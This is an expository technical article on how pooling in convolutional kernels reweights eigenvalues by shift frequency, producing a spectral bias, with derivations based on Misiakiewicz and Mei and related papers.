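# Spectral bias of convolutional kernels: how pooling and smoothing filters penalise high-frequency components of learned functions

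## What does a kernel method learn, and what does "high frequency" mean here?

Spectral bias is the tendency of a learning method to learn some components of a function sooner, and from less data, than others. Usually it learns the slowly varying components first and the quickly oscillating ones late or not at all. Convolutional kernels are a family of methods for images and other signals that compare two signals patch by patch, in imitation of convolutional neural networks. Many of them include a pooling step, which averages the comparison over neighbouring positions and gives these kernels a spectral bias of their own. For a signal whose ends join up in a circle, the size of that bias has an exact formula. Deriving it requires some background on kernels and a clear definition of "frequency", which researchers in this area use for at least three different things.

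### Kernels and kernel ridge regression

A kernel is a function K(x, y) that returns a number, roughly a score for how alike x and y are. One common kernel for images takes the inner product of the two images (the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products) and passes it through a fixed function h. To predict a value for a new image, a kernel method scores that image against every training image and takes a weighted sum of the scores, where training sets only the weights.

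A valid kernel has to be positive definite: for any finite set of inputs, the table of their pairwise scores, read as a matrix, has no negative eigenvalues. Every such kernel comes with a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, which holds everything the kernel can represent. It also comes with a measure of how big those functions are, the RKHS norm ‖f‖. A short argument by Mairal, in *A Kernel Point of View on Convolutional Neural Networks, part I*, shows what the norm measures. The kernel implicitly turns each input x into a long vector φ(x), and every function in the RKHS is linear in that vector, so

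|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

If ‖f‖ is small, f cannot change much between two inputs whose vectors lie close together. In that sense a small norm means a simple function, and the kernel determines which inputs are close.

Kernel ridge regression uses the norm as a brake. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2022), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, whose analysis supplies much of the exact theory of pooling, state the problem this way. Given n examples with inputs x_m and noisy values y_m, choose the f in the RKHS that minimises

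Σ_m (y_m − f(x_m))² + λ‖f‖².

The first term favours functions that fit the data, and the second penalises complexity. A very large λ forces f towards zero. As λ approaches zero, f approaches the smallest-norm function that passes through every training point, provided the matrix of scores is invertible. Finding f means solving one system of linear equations, with no random starting point and no local minima, which is a large part of why theorists like the method.

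### Why a small eigenvalue means a heavy penalty

Any such kernel splits into independent pieces:

K(x, y) = λ_1 ψ_1(x)ψ_1(y) + λ_2 ψ_2(x)ψ_2(y) + …

The functions ψ_i are the eigenfunctions and the non-negative numbers λ_i are the eigenvalues. λ without a subscript is still the regression penalty. "Independent" means that the product of two different eigenfunctions averages to zero over the inputs, and the square of each one averages to one.

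The split depends on both the kernel and the distribution of the inputs, and nobody can write it down for real photographs. *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024) instead solves the eigenvalue problem on an auxiliary dataset and runs the regression on the real one. Misiakiewicz and Mei choose an artificial distribution in which every pixel is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the kernel applies h to the inner product of two whole signals, the eigenfunctions are products of pixels, such as x_3, x_1x_2 or x_2x_5x_9, and all products of the same number of pixels share one eigenvalue.

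Now write a function as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients c_i. Its norm is

‖f‖² = Σ_i c_i² / λ_i.

The inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) has to equal K(x, y), so the coordinates of φ(x) are √λ_i · ψ_i(x). To get c_iψ_i(x) from that coordinate, its weight must be c_i/√λ_i, and the squares of these weights add up to the sum above. A component of size one therefore adds 1 to the sum if its eigenvalue is 1, and 25 if its eigenvalue is 1/25. If the eigenvalue is zero, the kernel cannot represent the component.

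The formula leads directly to what the regression recovers. Suppose the true function has coefficients c_i and the fitted one has coefficients a_i. With plenty of data, the squared error over n examples is about n times its average, and because the eigenfunctions are independent that average is Σ_i (c_i − a_i)². The quantity to minimise becomes

Σ_i [ n(c_i − a_i)² + λ a_i²/λ_i ],

which is a separate small problem for each component. Setting the derivative with respect to a_i to zero gives

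a_i = c_i · nλ_i / (nλ_i + λ).

So the regression keeps a fraction nλ_i/(nλ_i + λ) of each component and loses the rest. The fraction reaches one half when n = λ/λ_i. Take two components with eigenvalues 1 and 1/25, and a penalty λ of 100:

| Examples n | Fraction kept, eigenvalue 1 | Fraction kept, eigenvalue 1/25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 4% |
| 2,500 | 96% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 80% |
| 62,500 | 99.8% | 96% |

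The method learns the component with the larger eigenvalue first and needs 25 times as much data to learn the other to the same level. With enough data it can learn any component whose eigenvalue is positive, but with a fixed dataset it may in practice never learn one whose eigenvalue is small.

The derivation cheats slightly, since a finite sample does not keep the eigenfunctions perfectly independent. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give a better formula. On average the regression keeps λ_i/(λ_i + μ) of each component, where the effective penalty μ solves

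n = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + μ) + λ/μ.

If the last term dominates, μ is close to λ/n and we recover the simple fraction. Otherwise μ is larger than λ/n, and it stays above zero even with λ = 0 as long as the kernel has more components than there are examples. The fractions sum to at most n over all components, and to exactly n when λ = 0. Raising one eigenvalue can only increase the fraction for its own component and decrease the fractions for the others. The result for the sum is a theorem, but the formula for each component assumes that the kernel's features behave like independent Gaussian variables, which Simon and colleagues support with experiments rather than a proof.

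They illustrate the budget on a toy domain of ten points spaced around a circle, with n of the points as training data. A kernel that treats every rotation alike has ten eigenfunctions on this domain. They used each eigenfunction as the target, measured how much of it the method recovered, and added up the ten results. The total was n for every kernel they tried and approximately n for wide neural networks trained on the same tasks.

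As a rule of thumb, when λ is close to zero, regression on n examples captures roughly the n components with the largest eigenvalues. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2022) derives this rule from a heuristic calculation in statistical physics. Pooling changes the eigenvalues, so it changes which components regression captures.

### From wide networks to kernels

Much of the interest in kernels comes from neural networks. A network f(x; w) depends on its weights w in a complicated way, but near the random weights w_0 where training starts a straight-line approximation holds:

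f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w_0) + ⟨∇f(x; w_0), w − w_0⟩.

In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly for the output to change a lot, so under suitable scaling a linear approximation of the network around its initial weights stays good throughout training. The network then behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the gradients of its output with respect to the weights at initialisation. The inner product of two inputs' gradients is a kernel, called the neural tangent kernel.

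Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that, given enough width and data, the training error of a two-layer network shrinks separately along each group of eigenfunctions, at a rate set by the eigenvalue. In the idealised version, the error along eigenfunction i after training time t is proportional to e^(−ηλ_i t), where η is the learning rate. If one eigenvalue is 25 times smaller than another, the error along its eigenfunction therefore takes 25 times as long to shrink by the same factor, which is the same ratio as for data. They also studied inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's version of sines and cosines. Harmonics of lower degree are smoother and easier to learn.

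Misiakiewicz and Mei apply the same construction to a network with one convolutional layer followed by pooling, which gives a kernel that compares patches. This construction leaves out feature learning. Mairal, like Misiakiewicz and Mei, points out that the vector φ(x) depends only on the architecture, whereas a real network adapts its internal representation to the task.

### Shifts on a circle

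Take a signal of d pixels, x_1 to x_d, and join the ends, so that x_1 follows x_d. Moving every pixel k places round the circle turns the signal into

t_k·x = (x_{k+1}, …, x_d, x_1, …, x_k).

There are d different shifts, including the shift by zero. A shift by a followed by a shift by b is a shift by a + b, with d counting as zero, like hours on a clock. These shifts form a cyclic group. Real photographs don't wrap around like this, but the convention removes the edges, which spoil exact calculation.

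The discrete Fourier transform is the natural tool for anything that involves these shifts. For a list of d numbers a_0, …, a_{d−1} it computes

â_j = Σ_l a_l e^(−2πi·jl/d),  j = 0, …, d − 1,

where i is the square root of −1. The number â_j measures how strongly the list contains a wave that completes j cycles on its way round the circle. Textbooks tend to present the formula without explanation. Bamieh (2018), in *Discovering Transforms*, derives it from circulant matrices, in which each column is the previous column moved down by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the top. Here is one of size four:

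```
½  ¼  0  ¼
¼  ½  ¼  0
0  ¼  ½  ¼
¼  0  ¼  ½
```

The circulant matrix with first column (½, ¼, 0, ¼) replaces each of four numbers on a circle with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, which is a mild smoothing. It leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so the eigenvalue is 1. It halves (1, 0, −1, 0), one slow wave around the circle, and also (0, 1, 0, −1), so both have eigenvalue ½. It maps the fastest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), to zero, so the eigenvalue is 0. The eigenvalues 1, ½, 0, ½ are the Fourier transform of the first column.

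This works for every circulant matrix because such a matrix is a weighted sum of shifts, and shifting a Fourier wave only multiplies it by a constant. The matrix therefore multiplies the wave by the weighted sum of those constants, which is the Fourier transform of the weights. All circulant matrices of a given size share the same eigenvectors and differ only in their eigenvalues.

Pooling on a circle uses the same weights at every position, so a circulant matrix describes its effect on a kernel. This matrix multiplies the component at each frequency j by a single number, the frequency weight κ_j.

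### Three things called frequency

The waves in the four-number example are lists of numbers. A learned function f takes a whole signal and returns one number, and it needs its own notion of a wave. The one that matters for pooling comes from shifting the input and watching the output. Misiakiewicz and Mei define the j-th component of f as

f_j(x) = (1/√d) Σ_k e^(2πi·jk/d) f(t_k·x).

If the input shifts by one pixel, the value of f_j rotates by 2πj/d in the complex plane and its magnitude stays the same. The index j is the *shift frequency*. At j = 0 (the same as j = d), the component is invariant to shifts. At j = d/2, the highest frequency, its sign flips with every one-pixel shift.

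Misiakiewicz and Mei test their theory on two functions that differ only in shift frequency. Both add up the products x_i x_{i+1} x_{i+2} of three neighbouring pixels over all positions i, but the second alternates the signs. The first function has shift frequency 0 and the second has shift frequency d/2 (with d = 30 in their experiment).

The *degree* of a component is the number of pixels multiplied together in it, and it measures how abruptly the function changes as pixel values change. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026), a perspective and review on Fourier methods in machine learning, treats degree as the natural frequency for binary inputs. Its extreme case is the parity function, the product of all the pixels, whose output flips whenever any one pixel flips. For continuous inputs, the counterpart is the ordinary Fourier transform of f over its many input dimensions,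 and a function with a lot of high frequency can change sharply when a single pixel changes slightly.

These two notions are unrelated, and it is easy to find functions that score low on one and high on the other:

| Function of the signal (d even) | Shift frequency | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + … + x_d | 0 | 1 |
| x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − … − x_d | d/2 | 1 |
| x_1 · x_2 · x_3 · … · x_d | 0 | d |

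The parity function in the last row is as rough as a function of d pixels can be, and shifting the input does not change its value.

In everyday use, "high frequency" means fine detail in a picture, which is a property of the input and not of the function. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, warn against confusing this "image frequency" with the "response frequency" of the mapping that a network computes. A picture of constant brightness has only the lowest image frequency, while a sharp edge contributes high ones. On the circle, the signal +1, −1, +1, −1, … has the finest detail possible.

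Image frequency and shift frequency coincide for functions of degree one. For example, the sum with alternating signs in the table responds only to the finest detail in the signal, and it also has the highest shift frequency. For functions of higher degree, the two can differ. The number of places where neighbouring pixels have opposite signs directly measures fine detail, and is largest for the alternating signal and zero for a constant one. But this count stays the same however far the signal is shifted around the circle, so its shift frequency is 0. A penalty on high shift frequencies does not affect such a function, so the penalty is not equivalent to blurring the image.

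### The general spectral bias of neural networks

The broader literature on spectral bias concerns response frequency. It began in 2018 with two groups working independently. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) reported that networks capture the low-frequency components of a target first, which became known as the frequency principle. The name "spectral bias" comes from Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. They also added noise to the labels in a task on images of handwritten digits. Low-frequency noise worsened the network's best result, but high-frequency noise did little harm because the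 network fitted it only later in training.

In 2019, Xu and colleagues extended the evidence to larger networks, including the 16-layer image classifier VGG16, and to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. A Fourier transform over thousands of input dimensions is infeasible, so they either followed one direction through the data or split the output into a smoothed part and a remainder. The smoothed part converged faster in every case. They connect this to the known poor performance of networks on the parity function, whose spectrum is concentrated at high frequencies. Parity has shift frequency 0, so this failure is unrelated to shifts, and the general finding cannot substitute for a result about pooling. Xu, Zhang and Luo (2025) review later work in *Overview Frequency Principle/Spectral Bias in Deep Learning*.

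The bias is common but not universal. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) fitted sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x) with shallow networks of 8,000 units. Networks with the standard ReLU and tanh activation functions learned the lower frequencies first. With a tent-shaped activation function, this order disappeared, as their theory had predicted, because the eigenvalues that govern training are then similar in size.

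In *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, Wang and Gu (2026) study models that, like kernels, combine fixed functions with trainable weights. They show that such a model can miss a high frequency either because the fixed functions cannot represent it or because training is slow to reach it. They also prove conditions under which the model learns the lower of two frequencies first, and note that without such conditions it may not. This is consistent with the shrinkage formula for kernel ridge regression, which contains eigenvalues but no frequencies. A kernel that gave a fast oscillation a larger eigenvalue than a slow one would fit the fast one first.

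## What can a convolutional kernel learn without pooling?

Pooling multiplies each eigenvalue of a convolutional kernel by a factor, so we first need the eigenvalues without pooling. Misiakiewicz and Mei derive them exactly for a kernel with a single convolutional layer, on signals drawn uniformly from all sequences of ±1s.

### The kernel

Each signal has d overlapping patches of q neighbouring pixels. Patch k is x_(k) = (x_k, x_{k+1}, …, x_{k+q−1}), and the last few patches wrap round to the start. The kernel is

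H(x, y) = (1/d) Σ_k h(⟨x_(k), y_(k)⟩/q).

The kernel H compares each patch of x only with the patch of y at the same position. It divides the inner product of the two patches by q, so that the result lies between −1 and 1, applies the patch kernel h, and averages the d values. If the same pattern appears at position 1 in x and position 4 in y, no term in the average compares the two.

H is the neural tangent kernel of a very wide convolutional network that gives every position its own output weight. Although the network applies the same filters everywhere, H compares patches only at the same position. Terms that compare patches at different positions are multiplied by the product of two independent random output weights, and these products average to zero in the limit of infinite width. Sharing filters therefore has no effect on this kernel unless a pooling step follows.

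### Deriving the eigenvalues

For a set S of positions, let Y_S(x) be the product of the pixels in S. If S = {1, 3}, then Y_S(x) = x_1x_3, and the empty set gives the constant 1. These products are orthonormal. When two of them are multiplied, any pixel that occurs in both contributes x_i² = 1, so x_1x_2 times x_2x_3 is x_1x_3. Multiplying two different products therefore leaves a product of independent pixels with average zero, which also has average zero. Multiplying a product by itself gives 1. There are 2^d such products, as many as there are signals, so every function of the signal is a weighted sum of them.

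Now take a single pair of patches, u and v, and set z_i = u_iv_i. Each z_i is +1 or −1, and the inner product of the patches is z_1 + … + z_q. The score h(⟨u, v⟩/q) is then a function of the z_i that ignores their order. Written as a sum of products of the z_i, it must give every product of ℓ of them the same coefficient, ξ_{q,ℓ}. The product of the z_i over a set S is Y_S(u)Y_S(v), so

h(⟨u, v⟩/q) = Σ_ℓ ξ_{q,ℓ} Σ_{|S|=ℓ} Y_S(u)Y_S(v).

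The coefficient ξ_{q,ℓ} is the average, over random signs z, of h((z_1 + … + z_q)/q) · z_1z_2⋯z_ℓ. It is never negative, because h is a valid kernel. For h(t) = e^t it equals cosh(1/q)^(q−ℓ) · sinh(1/q)^ℓ, so each extra pixel in a product multiplies the coefficient by tanh(1/q), or roughly 1/q. For some choices of h, some coefficients are zero. For example, Misiakiewicz and Mei use a polynomial of degree 5 in their simulations, so ξ_{q,ℓ} = 0 for every ℓ above 5 and the kernel cannot represent a product of six or more pixels.

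The last step is to add up the patches. A product of pixels inside patch k is also a product of pixels of the whole signal, so each patch contributes ξ_{q,ℓ}/d · Y_S(x)Y_S(y) for every set S of ℓ pixels that it contains. A set that fits inside several patches collects a contribution from each. If r(S) is the number of patches that contain S, the total is

H(x, y) = ξ_{q,0} + Σ_S [r(S) ξ_{q,ℓ}/d] · Y_S(x)Y_S(y),

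where the sum runs over the non-empty sets that fit inside a patch, and ℓ is the number of pixels in S. This is Proposition 1 of the paper. Since the products are orthonormal, they are the eigenfunctions, and the numbers r(S)ξ_{q,ℓ}/d are the eigenvalues. The constant fits inside all d patches, so its d cancels.

To count the patches, take the shortest stretch of the circle that contains S and call its length the diameter γ(S). A window of q pixels can cover a stretch of γ(S) pixels in

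r(S) = q + 1 − γ(S)

positions, or in none if γ(S) is larger than q. Misiakiewicz and Mei assume that q is at most d/2, so that a patch cannot reach a set from both sides of the circle.

*Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation* (Aerni, Milanta and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition of the diameter that needs a small repair. It uses the largest distance between any two members of S, so with d = 6 and q = 3 it gives {1, 3, 5} a diameter of 3, although no patch of three pixels contains that set. The paper also explains the diameter as the length of the shortest stretch of pixels containing S, which gives the right count. The two definitions agree whenever q is at most a third of d.

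### Six pixels and patches of three

With d = 6 and q = 3, the patches are 123, 234, 345, 456, 561 and 612. If h has no zero coefficients, 25 of the 64 possible products have a positive eigenvalue. The last column uses h(t) = e^t.

| Product | How many of this kind | Patches containing each | Eigenvalue | Value for e^t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 1 | 6 | ξ_{3,0} | 1.178 |
| x_1 | 6 | 3 | 3ξ_{3,1}/6 | 0.189 |
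| x_1x_2 | 6 | 2 | 2ξ_{3,2}/6 | 0.041 |
| x_1x_3 | 6 | 1 | ξ_{3,2}/6 | 0.020 |
| x_1x_2x_3 | 6 | 1 | ξ_{3,3}/6 | 0.007 |
| all others, such as x_1x_4 or x_1x_3x_5 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products x_1x_2 and x_1x_3 have the same degree, but two patches contain the first and only one contains the second. The first therefore has twice the eigenvalue, so by the shrinkage formula, kernel ridge regression needs half as much data to fit it equally well. The gap widens with larger patches. At q = 10, neighbouring pixels share nine patches, while pixels at opposite ends of a patch share one.

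The eigenvalue of a product of pixels usually depends more on its degree than on how close together the pixels are. Aerni and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on h and with q growing as a power of d, the eigenvalue of a product of ℓ pixels lies between constant multiples of 1/(dq^ℓ) and 1/(dq^(ℓ−1)). Packing the pixels close together can therefore raise the eigenvalue by up to a factor of about q, roughly as much as removing one pixel from the product would.

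The kernel cannot learn the 39 products in the last row, however much data there is. Suppose the target is x_1x_2 + x_1x_4. The kernel can learn the first term, but every function it can represent is orthogonal to the second, so the average squared error never falls below 1.

What remains is the set of local functions, sums of the form g_1(x_(1)) + … + g_d(x_(d)) in which each term looks at one patch. If all the coefficients ξ_{q,ℓ} are positive, the RKHS is exactly this set. Its dimension is easy to count. Every non-empty set that fits inside a patch has a first pixel, for which there are d choices, and each of the q − 1 pixels after it is either in the set or not. Together with the constant, this gives

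d · 2^(q−1) + 1

independent functions, which is 6 · 4 + 1 = 25 in the small example. For d = 30 and q = 10, the sizes in the paper's simulations, it gives 15,361, whereas the space of all functions of 30 binary pixels has 2^30 dimensions, or about 1.07 billion. A kernel that applies h to the whole signal generally spreads its eigenvalues over all of that space, which is why it needs on the order of d^ℓ examples to fit a local polynomial of degree ℓ, against dq^(ℓ−1) for the patch kernel.

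### Every shift frequency gets the same weight

Shifting a set S around the circle changes neither the number of its pixels nor its diameter, so all d shifts of a product have the same eigenvalue. For example, the six neighbouring pairs in the table, from x_1x_2 round to x_6x_1, share one eigenvalue.

When eigenfunctions share an eigenvalue, any combination of them is again an eigenfunction with that eigenvalue. In particular, one can combine the shifts into waves,

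ψ_{j,S}(x) = (1/√d) Σ_k e^(2πi·jk/d) Y_{k+S}(x),

where k + S is the set S moved k places round the circle. The function ψ_{j,S} has shift frequency j, and its eigenvalue is r(S)ξ_{q,ℓ}/d for every j. In the language of pooling, the frequency weight κ_j is 1 throughout. Take the six neighbouring pairs once more, and add them up with equal signs (j = 0) or with alternating signs (j = 3), dividing by √6 in both cases. With h(t) = e^t both functions have a squared RKHS norm of about 25, so kernel ridge regression penalises them equally.

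In the simulations of Misiakiewicz and Mei, the unpooled kernel had the same test error on both three-pixel targets, the plain sum and the alternating one. A symmetry explains this without reference to eigenvalues. Flipping the sign of every second pixel turns the first target into the second and leaves the uniform distribution of signals unchanged. The kernel is also unchanged, because H pairs each flipped pixel of x only with the same flipped pixel of y, so the signs cancel. The two learning problems are therefore equivalent. A kernel that compares patches at different positions lacks this symmetry, because it can pair a flipped pixel with an unflipped one.

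Equal weights also mean that the kernel treats a pattern in one place as unrelated to the same pattern elsewhere. Evidence that x_1x_2 matters does not raise the estimate for x_4x_5. This is reasonable if the target depends on the order of its positions, but otherwise the kernel uses data inefficiently, and pooling can help.

### An earlier decomposition, with separate patches

Scetbon and Harchaoui (2020), in *Harmonic Decompositions of Convolutional Networks*, had already found the eigenfunctions of a kernel that compares only matching patches. Their patches contain real numbers instead of signs. They treat the patches as disjoint and scale each to length one, so an input is a list of points on spheres. They assume these points are independent and uniformly distributed. The eigenfunctions are products of spherical harmonics, one for each patch.

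Their kernel adds up the patch scores and then applies an outer function g to the sum. If g is a polynomial of degree D, the eigenvalue is zero for any product that involves more than D patches. With g(t) = t, each product can involve only one patch, which gives local functions again. A quadratic g lets pairs of patches interact, which the one-layer kernel H cannot do, so the older result is more general in this respect.

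It has no counterpart to r(S), however. Because the patches are disjoint, each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, and the formula for the eigenvalues does not change when patches swap places, so a product that joins two adjacent patches has the same eigenvalue as one that joins patches at opposite ends of the image. In H, the advantage of compact products comes entirely from the overlap between patches.

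That advantage also holds when pixel values are continuous rather than ±1. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) analyses the same unpooled kernel for pixels distributed uniformly on an interval with its ends joined, and for patch kernels that depend only on the distance between two patches. The eigenfunctions are then waves instead of products of pixels. A wave that spans u neighbouring pixels has an eigenvalue proportional to (q − u + 1)/d, which is r(S)/d with u as the diameter. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) restates the result with the same factor. For deeper kernels, *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) likewise finds larger eigenvalues for functions of nearby pixels.

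### What uniform data buys and costs

All of these results assume uniform data. In the derivation of Proposition 1, this assumption makes the products orthonormal and gives every patch the same distribution, so one expansion of h works for all of them. The exact error predictions that Misiakiewicz and Mei build on the proposition also need hypercontractivity, an inequality that keeps low-degree polynomials of the pixels from taking rare but enormous values. Aerni and colleagues note that mathematicians have proved it for only a few high-dimensional distributions, including the sphere and the ±1 hypercube. As alternatives, Misiakiewicz and Mei list independent patches, looser bounds, and heuristic methods from statistical physics such as those of Favero and colleagues.

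Favero and colleagues regard most of their assumptions about the data as technical conveniences. As a check, they ran local kernels on CIFAR-10 images, and the error again fell faster with smaller patches. This is decent evidence that locality helps on real images, but the experiment did not test the effect of shift frequency, where the assumption of uniform data matters a good deal.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. Take a circle of four ±1 pixels where half of the signals are constant and the other half have two adjacent +1s and two adjacent −1s, with every arrangement equally likely. Neighbours then have a correlation of ½ and opposite pixels have none. If h(t) = t, then H is ⟨x, y⟩/d for any patch size. On uniform signals, this kernel gives each of the four waves built from single pixels an eigenvalue of ¼. On the correlated signals, the eigenvalue is ½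 for the plain sum of the pixels, ¼ for the two waves of intermediate frequency, and 0 for the alternating sum, which is zero on every signal of this kind. The kernel is the same in both cases and has no pooling, so its bias towards low shift frequencies on the correlated signals comes entirely from the data.

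## How does pooling change the eigenvalues?

Pooling changes the kernel of a very wide convolutional network because all the positions in a pooling window feed the same output weight. Comparisons between patches at different positions, which average to zero without pooling, then survive. For a window of ω positions, Misiakiewicz and Mei define the pooled kernel as

H_ω(x, y) = (1/(dω)) Σ_k Σ_{s,s′} h(⟨x_(k+s), y_(k+s′)⟩/q),

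where k runs over the d windows, and s and s′ each run from 1 to ω. Within a window, H_ω compares every patch of x with every patch of y. A pattern at position 1 in x can now match the same pattern at position 4 in y, as long as some window covers both positions.

### How often two patches meet

Patches a and b appear together once for every window that covers both of their positions. If the positions are r apart, there are ω − r such windows, or none if r is ω or more. The formula then divides by ω, so the pair gets the weight

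M_r = 1 − r/ω for r < ω, and 0 otherwise,

and the kernel becomes

H_ω(x, y) = (1/d) Σ_{a,b} M_{a−b} h(⟨x_(a), y_(b)⟩/q).

For ω = 5 the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at distances 0 to 4. They measure how much the window overlaps a shifted copy of itself. (If ω is more than half of d, some windows join the two positions the long way round the circle, and these count too.)

The weight depends only on the distance between the positions, so the matrix of weights M is circulant. For d = 4 and ω = 2, its first column is (1, ½, 0, ½), which makes M twice the small smoothing matrix from the discussion of the Fourier transform. That matrix has eigenvalues 1, ½, 0 and ½, so M has eigenvalues 2, 1, 0 and 1.

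### Deriving Proposition 2

Each comparison of two patches expands into products of pixels, as in the unpooled case. The expansion always pairs a product in one patch with the product at the same positions in the other, so patches a and b contribute terms of the form Y_{a+S}(x)Y_{b+S}(y). Pooling therefore couples x_1x_2 with the shifted products y_2y_3 and y_3y_4, but never with y_1y_3 or with a product of three pixels.

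This splits the kernel into separate blocks, one for each shape, where two products have the same shape if one is a shift of the other. A shape S fits into a patch in r(S) places, and each place gives the same sum over a and b, so the block for S is

[r(S)ξ_{q,ℓ}/d] · Σ_{a,b} M_{a−b} Y_{a+S}(x) Y_{b+S}(y).

Without pooling, M is the identity matrix and this is the result from before. With pooling, M mixes the d shifts of the product, and we need its eigenvectors. Those of any circulant matrix are the Fourier waves, and the eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of the first column. The diagonal of M contributes 1. Each distance k occurs once to the left and once to the right, and the two complex exponentials add up to a cosine:

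κ_j = 1 + 2 Σ_{k=1}^{ω−1} (1 − k/ω) cos(2πjk/d).

Putting the waves into the block gives Proposition 2 of Misiakiewicz and Mei:

H_ω(x, y) = ωξ_{q,0} + Σ_S Σ_j κ_j · [r(S)ξ_{q,ℓ}/d] · ψ_{j,S}(x) ψ_{j,S}(y)*,

where S runs over the shapes, j over the d shift frequencies, and the star denotes the complex conjugate. Since κ_j = κ_{d−j}, one can also combine the waves at j and d − j into a real cosine and a real sine with the same eigenvalue.

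The d waves of a shape have equal eigenvalues in the unpooled kernel, and pooling makes these eigenvalues unequal. The derivation also assumes that q is at most d/2, which guarantees that the d shifts of a shape are all different. With d = 6 and q = 4, for example, the product x_1x_4 would fit inside a patch and return to itself after three shifts.

κ_j does not involve S, q or h. Pooling multiplies the eigenvalue of a wave built from single pixels by the same factor as one built from products of five pixels, and it leaves the effects of degree and diameter as they were.

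### A closed form for the weights

The sum of cosines has a simpler form. M counts pairs of positions in a window, so its Fourier transform is the sum of e^(2πi·j(s−s′)/d)/ω over all s and s′. This double sum factorises into a single sum times its own conjugate:

κ_j = (1/ω) · |Σ_s e^(2πi·js/d)|².

The inner sum is a geometric series, and working it out gives

κ_j = (1/ω) · [sin(πjω/d) / sin(πj/d)]².

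At j = 0 the fraction is 0/0 and its limit is ω, so κ_0 = ω. This function is called the Fejér kernel in the theory of Fourier series, where "kernel" has a different meaning than in kernel regression.

For d = 30 and ω = 5, the sizes in the simulations of Misiakiewicz and Mei, some of the weights are:

| Shift frequency j | Weight κ_j | Price 1/κ_j |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 0.22 |
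| 2 | 3.47 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2.09 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | infinite |
| 9 | 0.31 | 3.27 |
| 12 | 0 | infinite |
| 15 | 0.2 | 5 |

The last column gives the factor by which pooling multiplies a component's contribution to the squared RKHS norm. With a window of five, this factor is 1/5 for a shift-invariant component and 5 for an alternating one. By the shrinkage formula, the regression therefore needs 25 times as much data to recover the alternating component as well as the shift-invariant one.

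The simulations are consistent with the direction of this effect, since the kernel with ω = 5 did worse on the alternating sum of three-pixel products than on the plain sum.

The weights κ_j do not fall steadily as frequency increases. For example, the penalty is lower at j = 9 than at j = 5. Pooling still penalises high frequencies overall, since κ_j can never exceed 1/(ω sin²(πj/d)).

Pooling can also change which of two components the method learns first. For patches of ten pixels with h(t) = e^t and no pooling, the alternating sum of the neighbouring pairs x_ix_{i+1} has an eigenvalue about 11 times larger than the plain sum of the triples x_ix_{i+1}x_{i+2}, because each extra pixel in a product divides the eigenvalue by about ten. Pooling with ω = 5 reverses the order, making the triples' eigenvalue about 2.2 times larger than the pairs'. Misiakiewicz and Mei identify this mixing of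 eigenvalues as why the existing theorems for exact errors do not apply directly to local pooling.

### The weights add up to d

The thirty weights for ω = 5 sum to exactly 30, because the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, and every diagonal entry of M is 1, whatever the window. A wider window therefore only redistributes weight among the frequencies of a shape. With ω = 5, the seven lowest frequencies (j = 0 and j = 1 to 3, with their mirror images 27 to 29) have weights that sum to about 25.3, and the other 23 weights sum to about 4.7.

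The constant function is an exception. It has no higher frequencies to take strength from, and its eigenvalue simply grows from ξ_{q,0} to ωξ_{q,0}.

The conserved sum also depends on how one scales the pooling. The factor 1/(dω) in H_ω corresponds to adding up ω responses and dividing by √ω. An ordinary average divides by ω instead, which turns the weights into κ_j/ω. These equal 1 at j = 0, never exceed 1, and sum to d/ω, so pooling appears only to weaken components. The ratios between components are the same in both versions, and dividing the whole kernel by ω affects the regression in the same way as multiplying the penalty λ by ω. It is therefore safer to draw conclusions from the ratios than from whether a particular weight is above or below 1.

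### Very narrow and very wide windows

With ω = 1, each patch meets only its counterpart at the same position, every κ_j is 1, and H_ω is the unpooled kernel.

When ω = d, known in practice as global average pooling, the window covers the whole circle and every pair of patches gets the same weight. Then κ_0 = d and every other κ is zero, so the kernel can represent only shift-invariant functions, which have the form g(x_(1)) + … + g(x_(d)) with the same g at every position. For d = 30 and q = 10, if no coefficient of h is zero, the space the kernel can represent shrinks from 15,361 dimensions to 513, one for each shape plus the constant. In the simulations, the kernels with global pooling did not fit the alternating target at all. Their test error was at least 1, which is the error from predicting zero everywhere.

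Geifman and colleagues find the same structure in deep kernels with global average pooling, for pixels with several channels, such as colours. The eigenfunctions are again shift-invariant sums, here of products of spherical harmonics. The paper's kernels have a factor of 1/d², whereas H_ω with ω = d has a factor of 1/d, so the invariant functions keep a weight of 1 instead of d.

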